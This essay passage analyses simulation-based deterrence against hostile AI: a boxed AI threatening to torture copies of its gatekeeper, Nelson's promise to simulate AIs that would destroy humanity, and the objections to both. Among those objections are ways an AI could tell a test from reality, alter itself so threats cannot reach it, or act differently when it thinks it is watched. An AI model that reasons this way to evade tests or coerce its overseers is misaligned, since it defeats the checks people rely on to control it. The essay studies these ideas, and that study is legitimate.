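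Whether the larger number of copies helps him depends on whether he reasons by SIA or SSA. Suppose he is sure that the boxed AI is running a million copies of him, and he thinks there is one chance in a thousand that he will ever carry out his plan to create a trillion rewarded copies. Suppose also that the reward would be as good as the torture is bad. Under SIA, he expects a billion rewarded copies against a million threatened ones, so he is 99.9% sure that he is one of the rewarded copies, and he refuses. Under SSA with the narrow class, the number of copies he would create doesn't raise the probability that he will carry out the plan. He therefore gives only 0.1% credence to being a rewarded copy, and if he is selfish he releases the AI.

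The calculation also assumes that the rewarded copies are equally likely to exist whatever Dave does. But if he releases a hostile AI, he will probably never get to build a friendly one. So Dave has little reason to think he is one of the rewarded copies if he expects people like him to give in, and more reason if he expects them to refuse. The defence is therefore more useful for strengthening an existing decision to refuse than for persuading someone to refuse.

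Dave also has to keep his promise to create the copies. Once he has refused and switched off the boxed AI, creating them takes a lot of resources and can't change his earlier answer. The AI has the same problem with carrying out its torture. Dave's promise is somewhat more believable, because he might think it good to create happy people anyway. The copies would still have to relive five frightening minutes, and their makers would have to reconstruct Dave's state of mind long afterwards, probably without a detailed record.

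The reader who proposed the plan admitted that it wouldn't protect someone who thinks torture is far worse than bliss is good, and recommended that such people cultivate a more positive outlook. Changing one's ethics to resist a threat seems odd, and it isn't always necessary. If one torture outweighs a thousand blissful lives, a thousand times as many rewarded copies will restore the balance under SIA. The rewards fail only for someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Dave could instead promise a mild headache to every copy that *releases* the AI. With enough copies, this might persuade even someone with that view to refuse, and if every copy refused, none would get the headache.

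### Nelson's promise to a hostile AI

Nelson's 2007 proposal uses the same method against an AI that has already escaped human control. He imagined that in 2040 people would build either a friendly AI, in which case all would be well, or a hostile one whose only goal was to carry out a certain calculation to 400 decimal places. The hostile AI would be about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware to do this, killing everyone as a side effect.

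Nelson suggested that people publicly promise that, if they get the friendly AI, they will ask it to copy the hostile AI that might have existed, with the same goals, beliefs and observations, and to run the copy until it believes it is about to decide whether to destroy humanity. If the copy tries to destroy humanity, they will switch it off before it finishes its calculation. If it rewrites itself to be friendly and looks for a harmless way to do the calculation, they will let it finish. A real hostile AI that has read the whole internet will know about this promise, and may be unable to tell whether it is the real one in 2040 or the copy in 2050.

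The simulators don't have to threaten torture, because they only deny the copy something it wants. Suppose the AI has a 99% chance of finishing its calculation if it takes over the Earth and a 95% chance if it spares humanity, and the simulators keep their word. The AI does better to spare humanity if it thinks the probability that it is being simulated is above about 4%. If sparing humanity reduced its chance only from 99% to 98.9%, a probability just over 0.1% would be enough.

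Nelson thought people could promise to ask the friendly AI later which promise would have worked best, and then act as though they had made that one, instead of working it out in advance. He developed this idea into the Open Promise. It covers only promises that would take no more than about a hundred-thousandth of humanity's future resources and would break no ethical rules of the time, such as a rule against causing pain to simulated beings. Making the promise must also do a minimum amount of good. Lowering the chance of humanity's destruction from 50% to just under 49.9995% might be enough.

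In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), Nelson considered whether the promise would make any difference. People might not keep it, or might keep it in some trivial way that deters nothing. Or the friendly AI might run the simulations without being asked, because its decision theory recommended them, in which case the promise would be unnecessary.

### What should the AI believe?

The hostile AI can't use Elga's indifference principle to work out how likely it is to be a copy. In Nelson's simple version, the original exists in a world where humans failed to build a friendly AI, and the copy exists in one where they succeeded. The AI therefore has to judge how likely each world is. Nelson recognised that if it is sure humans could never have built a friendly AI, it has no reason to fear the promise.

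The AI also has to ask whether anyone would have simulated an AI with its particular goals. In an online discussion of the proposal, a critic argued that no one could simulate every possible AI, so each should think it unlikely that anyone has simulated it. Even among AIs that want to finish a calculation, the critic noted, one might want the digits of pi, another large primes, and another some constant that only a few mathematicians care about. Someone replied that the simulators need only draw AIs at random from roughly the range that humans might have built.

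The reply works better than it may seem to, because any particular hostile AI was also unlikely to be built. Suppose a friendly AI and a hostile AI were equally likely, there are a million equally likely designs for the hostile one, and a friendly AI would simulate a thousand of them, chosen at random. A given design then had one chance in two million of being built for real, and a thousand chances in two million of being simulated. An AI with that design should be 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation. If there is only a 1% chance that the simulators would keep the promise, it should still be about 91% sure. These results don't depend on the number of possible designs. The difficulty is sampling the designs fairly, since an AI of a kind nobody would think to include has no reason to worry.

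In *Message to Any Future AI*, Alexey Turchin directly addresses an AI that might harm humanity, and asks future friendly AIs to simulate the likeliest hostile ones in very large numbers. He also roughly estimates the chance that the AI is in a simulation designed mainly to test whether it harms its creators. He puts the chance that it is in a simulation at 50% or more, the chance that such a simulation tests its behaviour at 10% or more, and the chance that such a test is mainly about harming its creators at 10% or more. Multiplied together, these give at least 0.5%. Sparing humanity would take less than a millionth of the AI's eventual resources, so on these numbers its expected gain would be at least 5,000 times what it gave up.

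These percentages are guesses, and they leave out simulators with other wishes. If the AI thinks some simulators would reward it for destroying humanity, it has a reason to spare people only to the extent that a reward for sparing them is more likely. Nelson similarly warned that other arguments about simulations might outweigh his and make the AI's behaviour hard to predict. A public promise helps a little, because it specifies who would run the simulations and what they would want.

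The hostile AI could also start a brain race. Nelson's 2007 list of ways his plan could fail included an AI that reasons evidentially and decides to make many simulated copies of itself. If it let the copies that destroyed humanity finish their calculations, deciding to destroy humanity would be evidence that it was one of them. Turchin expects the friendly AI to win the race because it has more at stake. The hostile AI can avoid the race by giving up a tiny share of its resources, while the friendly AI would lose what it values most if it were beaten. This is plausible if both could eventually have similar resources, though it doesn't guarantee that the hostile AI will back down.

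### Goals that a simulation can't satisfy

Nelson chose a goal that suits his argument, because an AI can complete a calculation even inside a simulation, where a real computer still goes through the steps. But an AI that wants as many real paperclips as possible may not count simulated ones. Like a Mara who cares only about keeping the vault shut, it can then act as if it were certainly outside a simulation, and destroy humanity.

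The simulators might get around this by making real paperclips, outside the simulation, for every simulated AI that spares its humans. Suppose the AI values paperclips in proportion to the resources that go into them, and a friendly AI is as likely as a hostile one. Simulating more hostile AIs makes each one more confident that it is in a simulation, but it also divides the reward among more of them, and the two effects cancel. The AI therefore spares humanity only if doing so would take a smaller share of its resources than the share of their own resources that the simulators would put into paperclips. Nelson's limit of a hundred-thousandth for the simulators' share is enough if Turchin is right that sparing humanity would take less than a millionth of the AI's resources. It would be too little if even a small change of plan risked more than a hundred-thousandth of what the AI hopes to gain,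 which Nelson listed as another way to fail.

*Message to Any Future AI* records a version of the paperclip objection from Donald Hobson and offers several answers. The most convincing is that the AI's makers may be testing it before release. If it attacks the simulated humans, its makers will never release it, and there will be fewer real paperclips than if it had behaved. An AI that cares only about the outside world therefore has a reason to pass the test. This doesn't answer the objection to Nelson's original plan, because the simulators in that plan copy an AI that will never leave the simulation. The AI also has this reason to behave only while it thinks it may still be in a test.

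An AI can be dangerous even if its goal is one it can finish. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers an AI that wants exactly a million paperclips. After making them, it could keep counting and inspecting them, and build more computers to help it check, because it can never be certain that it hasn't made a mistake. Nelson's AI would likewise always have something to gain by taking over the Earth. But if the gain is only a slightly better chance of having got the calculation right, a small credence that it is in a simulation is enough to outweigh that gain.

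### Could the AI tell that it was in a simulation?

The plan fails if the AI can tell a simulated world from a real one. Critics in the online discussion argued that a superintelligent AI might notice small discrepancies, or work out that its universe doesn't contain enough resources to run such detailed simulations. One reply was that an AI that has always lived in a simulation can't know how much detail to expect from reality. The simulators could also add a rule that deletes any thought of being simulated from the AI's memory. One critic answered that such a rule would have to detect the thought wherever the AI stored it, even after the AI had redesigned its own memory, and that this is much harder than simulating physics.

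*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a smart AI would know when it had reached the real world. That world would be the first it had seen with simple physical laws and a plausible explanation of how the AI came to exist. It would also contain far more computing power than the AI needs to run. In the supplement's example, the AI makes a brilliant stock trade, and people respond with a billion trades over the next day. The AI's operators could fake a billion foolish trades, but they would find it very hard to fake how a real market of human-level traders reacts to a superintelligent one.

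This is a strong objection to a plan that AI developers might try today, training an AI in a series of larger and larger simulations so that it is still unsure whether it is in one when they release it. *Message to Any Future AI* recommends something similar, with a random number of levels, the last few almost equally realistic. Nelson's simulators are harder to catch, because they have a superintelligence working for them and could perhaps simulate the traders as well. But the supplement also gives two reasons to doubt that an AI would spare humanity for fear of simulators beyond the reach of its physics. There is no particular reason for such beings to care what happens to humans, and humanity's resources would be very useful to the AI early on. Nelson's promise answers the first point by specifying who the simulators would be and why they would care. It doesn't answer the second, which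 depends on how much the AI would give up by waiting or going elsewhere.

Current AI models can recognise some tests. The supplement cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. This is partly encouraging for Nelson's plan, which relies on an AI considering whether it is being tested. But the plan needs the AI to consider this when nobody is testing it, and the better a model gets at recognising tests, the more confidently it can conclude that it isn't in one.

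### An AI that makes itself unable to listen

The hostile AI could also prepare for the threat before it knows that there is one. One commenter suggested that before it first looks at the outside world, it might alter itself so that it can't understand threats of this kind. Anyone who later simulates it will see it make the change and realise that threatening it is pointless. Someone else worked out when this would pay. Let

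- *Pb* be the AI's chance of finishing its calculation if it takes over the Earth and nobody is simulating it,
- *Pg* be its chance of finishing if it spares humanity, and
- *Pn* be its credence that it isn't in a simulation.

An AI that can't understand the threat takes over the Earth wherever it is. It finishes only if it is real, so its overall chance is *Pb* × *Pn*. An AI that heeds the threat finishes with probability *Pg*. Making itself unable to understand therefore pays when

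*Pb* × *Pn* > *Pg*.

If *Pb* is 99% and *Pg* is 95%, the change is worthwhile if the AI is 97% sure that it is real (0.99 × 0.97 = 0.960), but not if it is only 90% sure (0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891).

An AI that fully understood the threat would ignore it under the same condition. So the change benefits the AI only if the simulators then stop simulating AIs that can't listen. In that case, an AI that had made the change could be almost certain that it was real, and it would benefit whenever *Pb* was greater than *Pg*.

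To remove that incentive, the simulators must keep simulating and switching off AIs that they know they can't influence. Like the boxed AI that threatens torture, they would have no reason to follow through unless they had bound themselves to do so or cared about keeping to a policy. The commenter who gave the condition assumed that they would do it anyway, and concluded that nobody should build an AI that rejects simulation arguments.

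Some AIs might be inherently unable to respond to deterrence by simulation. Nelson gives the example of AIXItl, a theoretical design for a general-purpose agent with limited computing power. It can't plan sensibly for a world that contains computers as powerful as itself, and a simulator's computer would be at least that powerful.

### Anthropic capture and the people inside

Bostrom calls it *anthropic capture* when an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation tries to behave in ways that its simulators would reward. He treats this as an esoteric possibility for limiting what an AI can do. The ordinary incentives he discusses, such as legal and economic penalties, depend on a balance of power, so they can't restrain an AI that is stronger than everyone else. A suspected simulator might still restrain such an AI, because the simulator's power doesn't depend on anything inside the AI's world.

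*Superintelligence* also describes a danger that applies to Nelson's simulators. Bostrom calls it *mind crime*, meaning harm that an AI does to conscious beings inside its own computations. A very detailed simulation of a human mind might be conscious, so an AI that created trillions of them to study human psychology and then deleted them might be doing something equivalent to genocide. He adds that an AI might also mistreat simulated people to blackmail others, or create them to make outside observers unsure whether they themselves were simulated.

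To convince a hostile AI that it is about to decide humanity's fate, the simulators may have to populate the simulation with people. If they switch it off when the AI attacks, those people die too, unless someone moves them elsewhere first. Nelson's exemption for unethical acts would probably rule this out, and his 2012 list includes the possibility that later ethical rules would forbid the whole project. The simulators could instead use figures that only look like people from outside, but the AI could then detect the simulation by examining one of them closely enough.
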